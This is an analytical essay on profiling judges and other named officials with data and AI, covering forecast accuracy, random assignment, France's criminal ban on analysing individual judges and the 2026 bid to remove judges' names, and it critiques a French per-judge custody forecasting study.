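# Where AI Help with Profiling Judges and Other Named Officials Should Stop

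## What it means to profile a decision-maker

Judicial analytics is the use of data to monitor, understand or predict how judges behave. Cesta (2024), in *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics*, applies the term to everything from hand-counted tables to machine learning. The same methods work on any named official, meaning an identified person who exercises public power over other people's cases, such as a patent examiner, regulator or legislator. Profiling such an official means automatically processing data about them to evaluate or predict their behavior. Lawyers have long done a rough version of this from memory and courthouse gossip, and software lets people without access to either do it too.

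A tenant who has missed the deadline for answering an eviction claim might ask an AI system how the judge named on the notice treats late filings. Many tenants miss that deadline. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded. Nearly 92 per cent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 per cent of tenants. People without lawyers already ask AI such questions. According to The Independent, Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, used ChatGPT and Perplexity to go through the judge's decisions and draft her appeal, and got her eviction overturned. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford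 researchers found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

Judges sometimes say publicly how they want cases handled. New York State courts' *Trial Part Rules* (2024) set out how Judge Karen May Bacdayan runs a housing courtroom in Brooklyn. If a tenant hasn't filed an answer by the time a case reaches that courtroom, the judge treats the tenant as having filed a general denial, which disputes all the landlord's claims, whether or not the tenant has a lawyer. Turning up late is riskier, since the judge may rule against an absent party 30 minutes after the scheduled time. In England, Local Government Lawyer's *Administrative Court practice statement on opposed applications for extensions of time* quotes Mr Justice Chamberlain complaining that too many requests for more time arrive at the last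 minute. An AI system that finds and explains these documents is doing what a good court clerk would do.

But the tenant can go on to ask how often this judge has excused lateness, what the judge will probably do this time, and how to word the explanation. The tenant might then ask whether the case could move to another judge, whether this judge is kinder in the afternoon, whether the judge has had a divorce or debts, and who might speak to the judge privately. Each question goes only slightly further than the one before. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a user's goal, could work through the whole list in one session, from searching the court's records to sending the messages.

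### Five acts

That conversation runs together five acts, and the objections to them are different.

*Describing* a public record means reporting what an official has published or decided: the standing rules, the rulings, the number of late answers accepted. *Forecasting* means estimating what the official will do in a future case. An estimate that uses the individual judge's identity or past record is a judge-level prediction. Cesta warns against drawing a sharp line between describing and forecasting, since the observation that a judge keeps finding one type of argument persuasive is formally a description but also helps to predict. For example, a report on Connecticut's housing courts by the People's Parity Project, an organisation of lawyers and law students, found that tenants did better before judges who had mainly represented people as lawyers than before judges who had represented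 organisations. The finding, covered by CT Mirror, describes past cases, but a tenant who looks up a new judge's career can use it to forecast how their own case will go.

*Tailoring* is choosing and ordering legitimate arguments for a particular decision-maker, in submissions that the other side can see and answer. For example, legal technology journalist Bob Ambrogi says in The Practice's *Data in the Court* (2022) that if a judge's past decisions rely on one appeals court in intellectual property matters, a lawyer should build the brief around that court's cases. Our tenant might likewise put a hospital letter first, because this judge's rulings on lateness have depended on documents.

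*Choosing or avoiding* the official means changing who hears the argument without changing the argument. The usual form is forum shopping, which means filing, timing or withdrawing a case to get a favourable court or judge. Such choices aren't always improper. Parties to an arbitration, a private alternative to court, often pick their own arbitrator, and companies sell data to help them do it. Cesta also accepts that a litigant who avoids a demonstrably biased judge may be acting in line with justice.

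The last act is *covert influence or pressure*, such as a private message to the judge, a favour, a threat that draws on family or money troubles, or a press story planted to frighten the judge. The Brooklyn rules strictly prohibit ex parte communications, which are contacts with the court without the other side's knowledge. A good forecast makes this act more dangerous because it shows what could sway the judge, and a file on the judge's private life makes it more dangerous still.

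Exploitation means using a predicted tendency to influence a decision by something other than open argument on the merits. Covert influence is always exploitation, and choosing which official decides sometimes is. For example, a leaflet for tenants can mention that a judge dislikes last-minute applications, but someone could also use that fact to provoke the judge into an outburst and then demand a replacement. Because legitimate and exploitative uses can rely on the same fact, it is hard to distinguish them with a rule based only on the data.

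### Why officials, and why judges in particular

A similar file on a neighbour would be hard to defend, but officials have power over other people. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2019) estimates that an eviction order raises a tenant's chance of using an emergency shelter in the following year by 3.4 percentage points, when the rate among tenants who avoid an order is 0.9 per cent. People with that kind of power usually have to give reasons for using it, and courts publish many of those reasons so that others can check them. One way of checking is to count. Cesta cites a widely publicised finding that one Australian judge took an average of 108 days to write a judgment, and suggests that the pressure from such publicity may be useful.

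This justification covers official conduct. It extends to a judge's health or marriage only when these bear on a real question of fitness or conflict of interest. Even for official conduct, people disagree about bulk data. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, distinguished access to information from access to databases in its 2018 ethical charter on AI in courts. In its view, anyone should be able to learn which judges sat on a panel, but courts should not release structured raw databases containing the names of professionals, because of the risk of misuse. This distinction made more sense when such databases were hard to build, but an AI agent that can read several thousand published rulings can build one itself.

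Judges also differ from elected politicians, who are supposed to care what their constituents want. A group that studies a legislator's votes and then tells her what her constituents want is doing ordinary politics. A judge is supposed to have no constituency to please. When the losing side accepts a ruling, it does so because it believes the ruling came from law and evidence, so pressure that would be legitimate on a legislator is an attack on the office of a judge. Patent examiners and regulators are somewhere in between, because they apply rules to individual files but under policies that elected governments can change.

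The contrast is imperfect because some judges do face popular votes, as CEPEJ notes, and politics can also affect appointed judges. Chen (2018), in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, reports that dissents in the US federal appeals courts become 5 to 6 percentage points more likely in the quarter before a presidential election, against an average rate of 8 per cent. It is much less certain whether analytics itself threatens independence. The fear is that judges who know their decisions are being tracked will drift towards the average. Cesta knew of no empirical work on whether this happens, and notes that a survey of 142 Australian judges about threats to their independence found no concern about analytics, though the judges may not have been forthcoming.

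### From court tables to commercial services

People have compiled statistics on courts for more than two centuries. Cesta traces the practice to 1805, when tables of criminal trials began to appear in English parliamentary papers. By 1827 France was publishing detailed statistics on judicial decisions. The early analysts used simple arithmetic to answer questions such as whether convictions had gone up, or how many there were for each acquittal in a given court.

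Mathematical statistics, founded between roughly 1890 and 1930, let researchers study how one thing varied with another, such as types of litigation with a city's economic and educational conditions. By 1935, reformers in the United States wanted data to guide how the courts were run. Charles Clark, the dean of Yale Law School, thought reliable figures invaluable and misleading ones "worse than none at all", but nobody was calling for regulation yet.

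In this century, machine learning made it practical to search large bodies of rulings for signs of what influences a judge's decisions. With machine learning, a computer finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Firms such as Lex Machina began selling the results. Governments had used such analysis to manage courts, and now litigants could buy it before a hearing to study an individual judge. France responded in 2019 by making it a crime to analyse individual judges, but the market kept growing elsewhere.

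### How good is a forecast?

Euronews (2019) reported that computers had predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy. Dory Reiling, a former judge, asked how accurate that really is, which nobody can tell from the figure alone.

Suppose our tenant's judge has ruled on 100 late answers, refusing 80 and accepting 20. Someone who knows nothing about the cases could guess "refuse" every time and be right 80 times. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right, and the base rate is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, here 80 per cent. A model with 79 per cent accuracy would therefore do worse than guessing "refuse" every time.

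Now suppose a better model predicts "accept" in 15 of the cases. It is right about 9 of them and wrong about 6, and it misses the other 11 acceptances. It has also correctly labelled 74 refusals, so its accuracy is 83 per cent. That sounds good, but it's only three more correct answers than the blind guess. A tenant mostly wants to know about the acceptances, and for those there are two separate measures. Precision is the share of predicted acceptances that were real, 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of real acceptances that the model found, 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. The F1 score combines them:

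F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This model's F1 score for acceptances is about 51 per cent. The blind guesser scores zero because it never identifies an acceptance. For refusals, the same 100 forecasts from the model score about 90 per cent, so anyone reading a published F1 needs to know which outcome it refers to, or whether it is an average over both.

None of this is useful if the model is tested on the same cases it was built from. With enough details to choose from, such as the day of the week or the length of the tenant's letter, software can fit any 100 past cases almost perfectly without finding a pattern that holds for new ones. An out-of-sample test guards against this by scoring the model on cases that were not used to build it. Later cases make the most demanding test because judges and law change. The Brooklyn rules can change without notice, and CEPEJ objects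 that a prediction system has to start again when a law is amended or the case law reverses.

Individual judges also have short records on any narrow question, which makes them harder to profile. If a judge has refused 7 of 10 late answers, the underlying refusal rate could be between about 35 and 93 per cent, given the usual margin of error.

The same problem undermines most attempts to find a judge's personal weaknesses. Chen collects studies linking rulings to things that should not matter. When US judges sentence defendants on their birthdays, they round down the number of days. Asylum judges are 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they granted the previous one, and 3.7 points more likely to grant one after a football win than after a loss. Chen separates the influences that ought to affect a ruling from those that ought not to. A highly accurate model would have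 to include the improper influences too, so accuracy is "not always a good thing". Chen wants to use such findings to remove bias from the law, but a litigant could try to use them to time a hearing.

The litigant would probably be wasting the effort. These are averages over a very large number of decisions by many judges. An analyst would need roughly 2,500 decisions after wins and as many after losses to reliably detect a 3.7-point gap in the record of one judge who grants about a third of claims. The football effect also nearly disappears when the applicant has a lawyer, so a litigant has more reason to find a lawyer than to check the football schedule.

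### Why random assignment matters

A refusal rate also means little without knowing how the cases reached the judge. A judge in a poor district may order more evictions than a colleague across town because more tenants there cannot pay. CEPEJ made this point against judge profiling, arguing that the figures may reflect the circumstances around a judge more than any bias. It placed judge profiling among the uses of AI that need further scientific study.

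Random assignment deals with much of this. If a court assigns cases randomly, each judge gets a similar mix over time, and a lasting difference in outcomes probably comes from the judge. Collinson and colleagues relied on random assignment in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and in New York City, where computers distribute most eviction cases among courtrooms. For each case, they measured strictness as the share of *other* cases that year in which the same judge (in New York, the same courtroom) ordered eviction. They excluded the case itself so that its result would not affect the measure. When they checked whether assignment was random, they found that tenants' characteristics helped predict who would be evicted but did not meaningfully predict how strict the assigned judge was.

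The differences were modest. About 65 per cent of the Cook County cases ended in an eviction order, as did about 35 per cent of the non-payment cases in New York. In Cook County, the gap between a lenient judge (stricter than only a tenth of the field) and a strict one (stricter than nine tenths) was 7 percentage points. In New York, where the comparison was between courtrooms, it was 6. A gap of that size matters a good deal across thousands of households but helps very little in predicting one tenant's outcome. In Cook County the best guess is an eviction order under either judge, so the judge's name alone would hardly ever change the prediction.

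Random assignment also makes it harder to choose a judge, since nobody filing a case knows who will get it. But Cesta notes that once the court has assigned the case, knowing the judge's leanings may still give one side leverage in settlement talks, and a settlement can end the dispute before the judge decides anything.

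## France's criminal ban on analysing individual judges

France publishes the names of its judges but makes it a crime to reuse the identity data of magistrates or court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The ban comes from Article 33 of the Act of 23 March 2019, a broad reform of the justice system. It is now in Article L. 111-13 of the judicial organisation code, for the civil and criminal courts, and Article L. 10 of the administrative justice code, for the courts that hear disputes with public authorities. The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen wrote in *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) that no country had explicitly banned research on individual judges before.

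### The offence, word by word

*Identity data* primarily means the names of registry staff and magistrates, a word that in French covers prosecutors as well as judges. It does not include data about lawyers, patent examiners, regulators, legislators or whole courts. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* quotes Louis Larret-Chahine, co-founder of the French legal analytics company Prédictice, who called the law "a complete shame for our democracy" but expected the company to get round it by analysing courts instead of judges. In a small court where one judge hears every case of a certain kind, analysing the court's decisions in those cases would still profile that judge.

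In open-data law, *reuse* means using public information for something other than the public task that produced it. The Constitutional Council, which reviewed the ban in 2019, described the ban as covering names in decisions that the courts make available electronically. If that is the limit, a lawyer commits an offence by tallying a judge's decisions from the court's website, but not by compiling the same tally from notes taken in the courtroom. It is less clear whether the ban covers paper copies, which courts supply to outsiders under a different article. Two members of the National Assembly, Bergantz and Miller (2026), point out in *Rapport sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* that judges have no specific protection under that article.

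The words *purpose or effect* make the offence wider than a ban on deliberate profiling. Someone might build a search engine for tax rulings with no intention of profiling judges, and the wording would still cover it if users could rank judges with the results.

"Analyse" is the broadest of the four verbs and seems to cover almost any description of a judge's record. "Predict" covers forecasting. So the ban reaches the first two of the five acts in the tenant's conversation, describing and forecasting, but not the other three. A lawyer who tailors an argument, a litigant who manoeuvres for a different judge and a person who threatens one are all outside this offence unless they analysed the judge first. Other laws may deal with the threat.

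The verbs apply only to a judge's *professional practices*. A file on a judge's divorce or debts is not, on its face, covered, though data protection law would apply to it. Linking the divorce to the judge's rulings would bring the file within the ban. Because the practices may be "real or supposed", a correct count of a judge's rulings is as unlawful as an invented one.

The deputies who drafted the ban borrowed its penalties from Article 226-18 of the penal code, which punishes the unfair collection of personal data with up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000 (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018, *Amendement n° 1425*). Articles 226-24 and 226-31 add supplementary penalties, and the sanctions in France's 1978 data protection act also remain available. The five-year maximum that shocked foreign commentators therefore already existed in French law, and a student who counts a judge's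 rulings faces the same maximum as a company that harvests personal data by underhand means.

### How open data led to a ban

The Act of 7 October 2016 for a Digital Republic provided for every court decision to be published online, free of charge. Until then, the French courts had published only a selection. According to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), written by a working group under the former judge Daniel Ludet, parliament added this provision by amendment, with no prior study of its effects. Bergantz and Miller put the number of decisions online at about 1.9 million and expect the courts eventually to add some 3.3 million a year.

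Also in 2016, Michaël Benesty, a lawyer who worked with machine learning, used such data to build SupraLegem with Anthony Sypniewski. The website labelled decisions by court, panel, topic and winning side. Langford and Madsen's Verfassungsblog article, which Benesty checked for facts, reports that the site showed some judges rejecting almost every asylum request and others rejecting few. The judges' union that complained about the site referred instead to "foreigners' law", a wider field that includes expulsions.

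Langford and Madsen consider this compelling evidence of bias, because the sample was large and the judges received cases at random. They give no figures to support either claim. Even if assignment was random, the gap doesn't show whether the strict judges or the lenient ones were departing from the law.

Writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, Benesty recalls the project as a side tool for tax work that was never meant to score judges, and says that judges' names "don't improve the model; they change the ethics." The administrative judges' union told the government that the site had ranked judges. Both accounts can be right, since anyone can use a tool that sorts decisions by panel and winner to rank judges.

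Langford and Madsen write that judges did not comment on the analysis when Benesty sent it to them in advance, but soon after the website went up, lower-court judges flooded Benesty with emails and their union published several critical articles.

The government had meanwhile asked Loïc Cadiet, a law professor, to work out how to apply the 2016 act. *L'open data des décisions de justice* (Ministère de la Justice, 2017) sets out the twenty recommendations that the members of his mission agreed on. They could not agree on whether published decisions should carry judges' names, so they made no recommendation on that point. Cadiet advised caution in the covering letter, speaking only for himself.

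Judges also disagreed among themselves. According to Benesty's summary of the hearings, three of the four unions warned against publishing names. The Union syndicale des magistrats, for judges and prosecutors in the ordinary courts, feared that the media, managers and even promotion boards would start comparing individuals. The two unions of administrative judges worried about labels such as "for" or "against" foreigners and about a rush of requests to replace particular judges. All three cited SupraLegem. The fourth union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, objected on principle to removing names and said that magistrates must not hide.

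Parliament then considered two models. The Senate wanted the courts to publish decisions in a way that prevented the re-identification of judges and any direct or indirect threat to their freedom of judgment. That would have meant removing judges' names before publication. The National Assembly's law committee chose to remove the names of parties and third persons, such as witnesses, and to hide a judge's name only where publishing it would endanger someone's safety or privacy.

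On 3 November 2018, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) proposed a further safeguard in *Amendement n° CL725*, a ban on all reuse of judges' names, but then withdrew it. Twelve days later Terlier and colleagues tabled the version that became law, which bans reuse for the four listed purposes. They wanted to prevent rankings in which one judge looks harsher than another, or seems to side with women claimants more often than with men. The second example is an odd choice, because a judge who really did favour one sex would be breaking the law, and comparing that judge's rulings is one of the few ways to find out.

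### The Constitutional Council's reasons

A group of deputies took the act to the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they come into force. They argued that knowing more about how judges decide would put litigants on a more equal footing, so banning people from acquiring that knowledge breached equality before the law and the right to a fair trial. The Council rejected both objections in two short paragraphs of decision 2019-778 DC of 21 March 2019.

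According to the Council, parliament wanted to stop people from using personal data to profile justice professionals based on their decisions. Such profiling could lead to pressure on them or to strategies for choosing a court, and either could distort the working of justice. The Council held that the ban does not draw an unjustified distinction between litigants or upset the balance between the parties' rights.

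The harms that the Council names, pressure on judges and forum shopping, would come later than the analysis of judges, but the Council let parliament prevent them by outlawing the analysis itself. It did not ask whether a narrower measure, such as random assignment of cases, would be enough. Its answer on equality also assumes that the ban affects everyone equally. If some lawyers keep profiling judges discreetly, the people who lose the information are those who could have found it only on a public website.

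The decision is also narrower than its result suggests. The deputies did not argue that the ban restricts freedom of expression or research, and the Council did not discuss either, adding only its usual formula that the provision breaches no other constitutional requirement. The Council approved the sentence that contains the prohibition but did not rule on the sentence that sets the punishment.

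### Who is caught

The article has no exemption for scholars, journalists, lawyers or private individuals. Langford and Madsen therefore argue that it outlaws ordinary legal scholarship as well as data science. Lawyers routinely attribute doctrines to particular judges, and American scholars speak of "the Warren Court" after its chief justice. Anyone who says that a judge's rulings on a subject have something in common is analysing that judge's professional practices. One study of French custody decisions goes much further by building a separate model for each judge, which is close to what the article describes.

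Langford and Madsen base their legal argument on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A state that restricts it must have a legitimate aim, go no further than a democratic society needs, and write the restriction clearly enough for people to foresee how it applies. Langford and Madsen accept that France arguably has a legitimate aim, because the European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to shield judges from destructive and unfounded attacks. But they think the ban fails the other two requirements. It covers all research, commercial or not, and the possible sentence is severe.

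The history of the text supports a milder reading. Terlier and colleagues wrote about ranking and profiling, and the Constitutional Council spoke of processing personal data. A law professor who criticises one judgment in a journal is doing neither. Langford and Madsen also wonder whether French police might arrest them for studying French judges who sit on international courts, but those judges' names don't come from the French decisions that Article L. 111-13 opens to the public. But neither limit appears in the sentence of the law that a prosecutor would use. A careful scholar has to rely on the explanatory note to an amendment, which is poor protection when the maximum penalty is five years in prison.

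The ban creates a more practical difficulty for lawyers. A party who believes a judge is biased can ask for another one, but must give reasons. The lawyers who plead before France's highest courts told Ludet's group that such a request requires knowledge of the judge's career. If the reasons come from a pattern in published rulings, the lawyer has analysed a judge's practices to exercise a right that the procedural code grants. Journalists face a similar difficulty, because although a report on one controversial ruling is probably safe, a newspaper that compares sentencing by the judges of one criminal court is doing what the amendment was meant to prevent.

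AI users can commit the offence very easily. The Cour de cassation, the highest civil and criminal court, lets anyone download decisions in bulk through an interface built for software. A French tenant like ours could ask an AI agent to fetch a judge's rulings on rent arrears, count the outcomes and predict the next one. If the agent also compares the judge with a colleague, the request involves all four verbs in the ban. The ban makes no exception for private use, and it doesn't specify whether the tenant, the company that runs the agent, or both count as reusing the data.

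Ludet's group heard more than 60 people in the first half of 2025 and found no prosecutions under the ban. On that basis, the Ministère de la Justice report describes the offence as ineffective. Without prosecutions, it appears that no criminal court has had to decide between the broad and mild readings.

However, the same report also records that the ban keeps legal publishers and technology companies from analysing individual judges in the open data. The group believed that others still profile judges discreetly, starting with a simple web search, and that the ban is useless against people abroad. It gives no estimate of how common this discreet profiling is, and it would be hard to count.

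### What the magistrates say

The main union of judges and prosecutors, the Union syndicale des magistrats, finds the ban inadequate for the opposite reason. In May 2025 it told Ludet's group that publishing names puts insidious pressure on judges, threatens their safety and produces misleading statistics (Union syndicale des magistrats, 2025).

The union makes a good point about statistics. It says a presiding judge in a criminal court can get a reputation for being lenient or harsh, even though the decisions come from a panel whose members change at almost every hearing. French panels also issue a single decision with no published dissents, so outsiders can't see how each judge voted. With a great many cases, an analyst could use the changing membership to separate one judge's influence from that of colleagues, but few people who share a league table on social media will have done this.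 The objection doesn't apply to judges who sit alone, and a count of their rulings can be fair.

The union argues that hostile attention to judges' records puts pressure on them, so that they can no longer decide calmly and by law alone. It gives no example of a judge who changed a ruling for this reason. Judges are unlikely to admit to this, so the lack of an example doesn't prove much either way.

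The safety argument draws on specific cases. One judge was collecting a child from school when another parent demanded an explanation for an acquittal. A judge who rules on the detention of migrants faced complaints about those rulings while on holiday. Several women told the union that they work under their maiden names to protect their children. In the first case, however, the parent had learned the judge's name from the press. Ludet's group looked for threats or confrontations that came directly from the open data and confirmed only one. Holidaymakers had found a magistrate's decisions online and demanded that the magistrate justify them. This may well be the same incident as the holiday complaints described above.

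The group found that most threats come during the trial, before any decision goes online. The 2025 annual report of the Conseil supérieur de la magistrature, which oversees the careers and discipline of French magistrates, is consistent with this finding. Its members describe intimidation that doesn't require a database, by organised criminals and politicians who attack judges by name over particular investigations and rulings.

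A ban on profiling would do little for any of these judges. The holidaymakers needed only a name and some rulings, and both are still legally available. The union recognises this and complains that people can spread the results of such searches quite freely despite the offence. It also finds the existing remedy for individuals inadequate. A judge in danger can ask the president of the court to remove the name from a decision, and can appeal against a refusal. But the union says that by the time the judge wins, search engines have indexed the page, and it is almost impossible to get it removed from their results.

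The union therefore asked for names to be removed (*occultation*) from every published decision. In June 2025 it repeated the demand in a joint letter with a clerks' union, arguing that generative AI was making the threats worse (UNSA-SJ et USM, 2025). The two unions also pointed to a new law against drug trafficking that lets prison staff use a service number instead of their names.

### The 2026 attempt to remove the names

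Ludet's group agreed with the unions almost unanimously. It reasoned that in 2017 people could defend publishing names by arguing that it made case law more predictable, but that using the names for that purpose has been a crime since 2019. Publishers also told the group that they would lose nothing if the names disappeared. Because publishing the names was still risky and no longer had that benefit, the 2025 Ministère de la Justice report recommended removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers while keeping the offence. Publishers and researchers could get fuller versions under licence, and users would pay for the service.

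Opponents answered that judges owe the public an account of what they do. French judgments open with the words "in the name of the French people", which the two sides interpreted differently. According to a 2018 text in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the phrase means that justice must be transparent and that a judge who rules cannot claim privacy. Ludet's group took it to mean that the judgment comes from the institution, so the individual judge's identity matters less than in English-speaking countries. The group also distinguished between the trial, where the parties must know who is judging them, and the later publication of the judgment. Anyone with a legitimate reason could still request a full copy.

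The government put the proposal into Article 10 of its 2026 bill on criminal justice and respect for victims. According to Bergantz and Miller, the aim was to prevent the profiling, scoring and automated evaluation of magistrates that digital tools and AI had made possible. Article 10 covered judges, lay judges, prosecutors, clerks and lawyers. It also extended name removal to the copies that courts give to outsiders, because otherwise anyone could get the names by writing to the registry.

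Bergantz and Miller asked the ministry why it wanted to keep the criminal offence if no names were left to misuse. The ministry replied that software might still identify the judge, especially in a small court where one judge handles a whole subject, which amounts to admitting that removing names would not end profiling.

The Senate passed the article but excluded lawyers from it, reasoning that they did not face the same dangers as court staff. The Assembly's two rapporteurs, Bergantz and Miller (2026), tried to reinstate them through *Amendement n° CL362*. Lawyers' representatives opposed removing any names, but had said that if judges' names were removed, lawyers' names should be too. The Assembly's law committee instead adopted amendments from three left-wing groups to delete the article, then rejected the entire bill.

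The full Assembly, which isn't bound by a committee's rejection, took up the Senate's text later in June and deleted Article 10 again. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that decisions without names would be harder to understand and that defendants' rights might suffer. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, added that access would be unequal, because wealthy private companies could go on building their own databases or reconstruct the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers could not. In July 2026 the joint committee of the two chambers left the article out.

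France therefore still publishes judges' names and punishes people for profiling them. The deputies who kept the names public did not propose lifting the ban, which leaves a gap in their argument. K/Bidi and colleagues say that knowing who the prosecutors are helps people analyse how the courts really work, but prosecutors are magistrates, and analysing what a named magistrate does is a criminal offence.

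### Removing names instead of banning their use

Luxembourg removes judges' names from published decisions, according to the Union syndicale des magistrats, which says European law allows this. Forteza and Belhamiti told the French parliament in 2018 that no country in Europe did so. If the union is right, the practice is either recent or was little known at the time.

Removing judges' names from rulings is easier to enforce than the French ban, because the courts do it before anyone can misuse the data. It also makes it somewhat harder for an angry reader to identify a judge, which the ban does not. But it hides the name from every reader, including those who only want to know who signed a ruling. CEPEJ's charter would let anyone learn that.

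Withholding judges' names may not prevent people from re-identifying them. The French ministry's worry about small courts should apply even more in a country as small as Luxembourg. Ludet's group also notes that language software can recognise drafting habits and so help identify people whose names are missing. An AI agent with a few signed judgments from another source could try to match them to the unsigned ones. It is not known how often this would work with French or Luxembourg judgments.

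The Ministère de la Justice report shows that other countries restrict the data at different points. German courts usually leave judges' names in, but by one estimate they publish only about 1 per cent of their decisions, too few for a fair picture of most judges. Spain publishes many decisions, but in a format that software cannot easily process in bulk, and it reserves usable versions for publishers with an agreement. The United States keeps the names, lets people reuse the decisions freely and leaves the consequences to the market.

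## One model for each judge: the French custody study

Six years after the ban, the French law professor Zambrano wanted to know whether two judges given the same file would reach the same result (*The Judge Variable*, 2025). Judges tend to object to being tested this way, so Zambrano trained a separate forecasting model on the past rulings of each of thirteen French judges and used the models as stand-ins.

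The cases are appeals over where a child will live after the parents separate. The civil code lets judges place the child with one parent or have the child alternate between both. It lists factors to consider, such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but doesn't rank them. Zambrano chose the subject because it gives judges so much discretion. The results may therefore not apply to areas where the law gives them less.

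The judgments came from JURICA, a database of appeal rulings, and cover all 36 French courts of appeal, mostly between 2007 and 2017. One judgment can decide where several siblings live, so Zambrano counted each child separately, which gave 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases. The child went to the mother in 67 per cent of the rulings and to the father in 22 per cent, and the parents shared residence in the rest.

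### From judgment to forecast

Llama 3.3, a large language model that Meta lets anyone download, first filled in a form for each judgment, recording the outcome and 31 facts. These facts included what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, the parents' conduct, such as abuse or addiction, and practical matters such as housing and distance from school. Nobody checked the 31 facts, but Zambrano checked the outcomes against 500 hand-labelled rulings and found that Llama had about 96 per cent of the appeal outcomes right.

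Three standard classifiers then learned to predict the outcome from the facts. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of simple questions. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A support vector classifier finds the boundaries that best separate the three outcomes.

Thirteen presiding judges had more than 300 rulings each. For each of them, Zambrano trained a model on 80 per cent of the judge's rulings and tested it on the other 20 per cent. Zambrano trained and tested the general model the same way on the 11,975 rulings of the other judges, roughly 1,300 of them with about nine rulings each. Zambrano writes that the general model had 20 to 100 times more material than each judge's model, but the paper's counts give 15 to 39 times.

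The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each of the three outcomes. Shared residence therefore counts as much as residence with the mother, although it is much rarer.

### Comparing like with like

Zambrano's headline result is that the best single-judge model reached 92.85 per cent and the general model 82.63 per cent. These two figures shouldn't be compared directly. The first is the highest of 78 results (thirteen judges, three classifiers and two runs) and comes from 63 test rulings by one judge, whom Zambrano calls Orillon. The second comes from a different classifier and 2,376 rulings by other judges.

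Orillon's model was right for 60 of the 63 children. Always guessing "mother" would have been right for 41, but its macro-F1 would be only 26 per cent because it scores zero on the other two outcomes. The uneven mix of outcomes therefore does not explain Orillon's high score.

The small number of rulings is a bigger worry. Only seven of the 63 children had shared residence, and if the model had mistaken one of those seven for a win by the mother, its score would have fallen to 90. In the second run, Zambrano slightly changed the mix of outcomes in the training data. The same classifier then got 57 right instead of 60, and the score dropped to 86.5. For another judge, the same change raised the random forest's score from 76 to 86 and lowered the support vector classifier's from 87 to 79.

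Zambrano also reports a fairer comparison for the second run, which applies both models to the same judge's test rulings. The averages below are based on those results.

| Classifier | Judges whose own model beat the general one | Average gain, in points of macro-F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 | +0.2 to +14.6 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | about 3 | −5.5 to +10.9 |
| Support vector | 9 of 13 | 5.8 | −2.4 to +17.2 |

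A judge's own model typically gains 3 to 6 points over the general one, about half the headline figure. With the support vector classifier, four judges' own models did worse than the general one, including Orillon's.

Zambrano also tried each judge's model on the other judges, and scores usually fell. Orillon's random forest scored 90 on Orillon's own rulings and between 73 and 85 on those of the other twelve. Zambrano concludes that judges follow their own rules, which don't transfer. Some results don't fit that conclusion, including the highest score in the random-forest comparison, 92.1, which came from applying one judge's model to a judge at a different court. That second judge's own model scored only 84.7.

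### What else could produce the gain

A win in 31 of 39 comparisons is unlikely to be luck, but something other than the judge's habits may have contributed, most likely the presence of siblings in the data. Siblings have the same parents, so most of the 31 facts about each child are identical, and courts presumably tend to keep them together. If one sibling is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model can predict the second child's outcome from the first's.

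Zambrano doesn't describe any step to keep children from the same family in the same set. Each of the thirteen test sets is exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, rounded up, which would be unlikely if families had been kept together. With 1.8 children per case on average, most children probably have a sibling in the data, and a given sibling has a four-in-five chance of being in the training set.

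This flaw favours the result that Zambrano was looking for. A judge's own model was trained on siblings of the children it is tested on, while the general model and the other judges' models were not. Single-judge models would therefore seem to predict their own judge's rulings well and other judges' rulings poorly, even if all judges decided alike. How much of the 3 to 6 points this explains is unknown, but it would be easy to rerun the experiment with siblings kept together in either the training set or the test set. Some test rulings are also older than some training rulings, so the models sometimes predict a 2010 case with the help of cases from 2015.

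The judge is also hard to separate from the court. One of the thirteen judges accounts for 360 of the 372 rulings from an overseas court, so that judge's model is in practice a model of the court, including its local lawyers and families. For one judge who had moved between two courts, a random forest trained on the rulings of a colleague from one of them scored 86.6, close to the 87.0 scored by the judge's own model and well above the general model's 80.5. A second colleague's model did no better than the general one.

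French appeal courts normally decide in panels of three, but Zambrano attributes each ruling to the presiding judge alone. If the same three judges sat together for years, the presiding judge's model describes all of them, and if the other two rotated, their influence is noise in that model. *Does Gender Diversity in Panels of Judges Matter?* (Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues, 2022) avoided this difficulty by studying panels in French child support cases.

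Zambrano gives no evidence that cases were assigned to the judges at random either. The share of children placed with the mother ranges from 58 to 75 per cent across the thirteen judges, and some of that spread may come from differences between the families. This may not matter for forecasting, since a pattern is useful whatever causes it. But how cases were allocated matters a great deal for Zambrano's larger conclusion that the judge's identity influences the outcome.

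### Facts written down after the verdict

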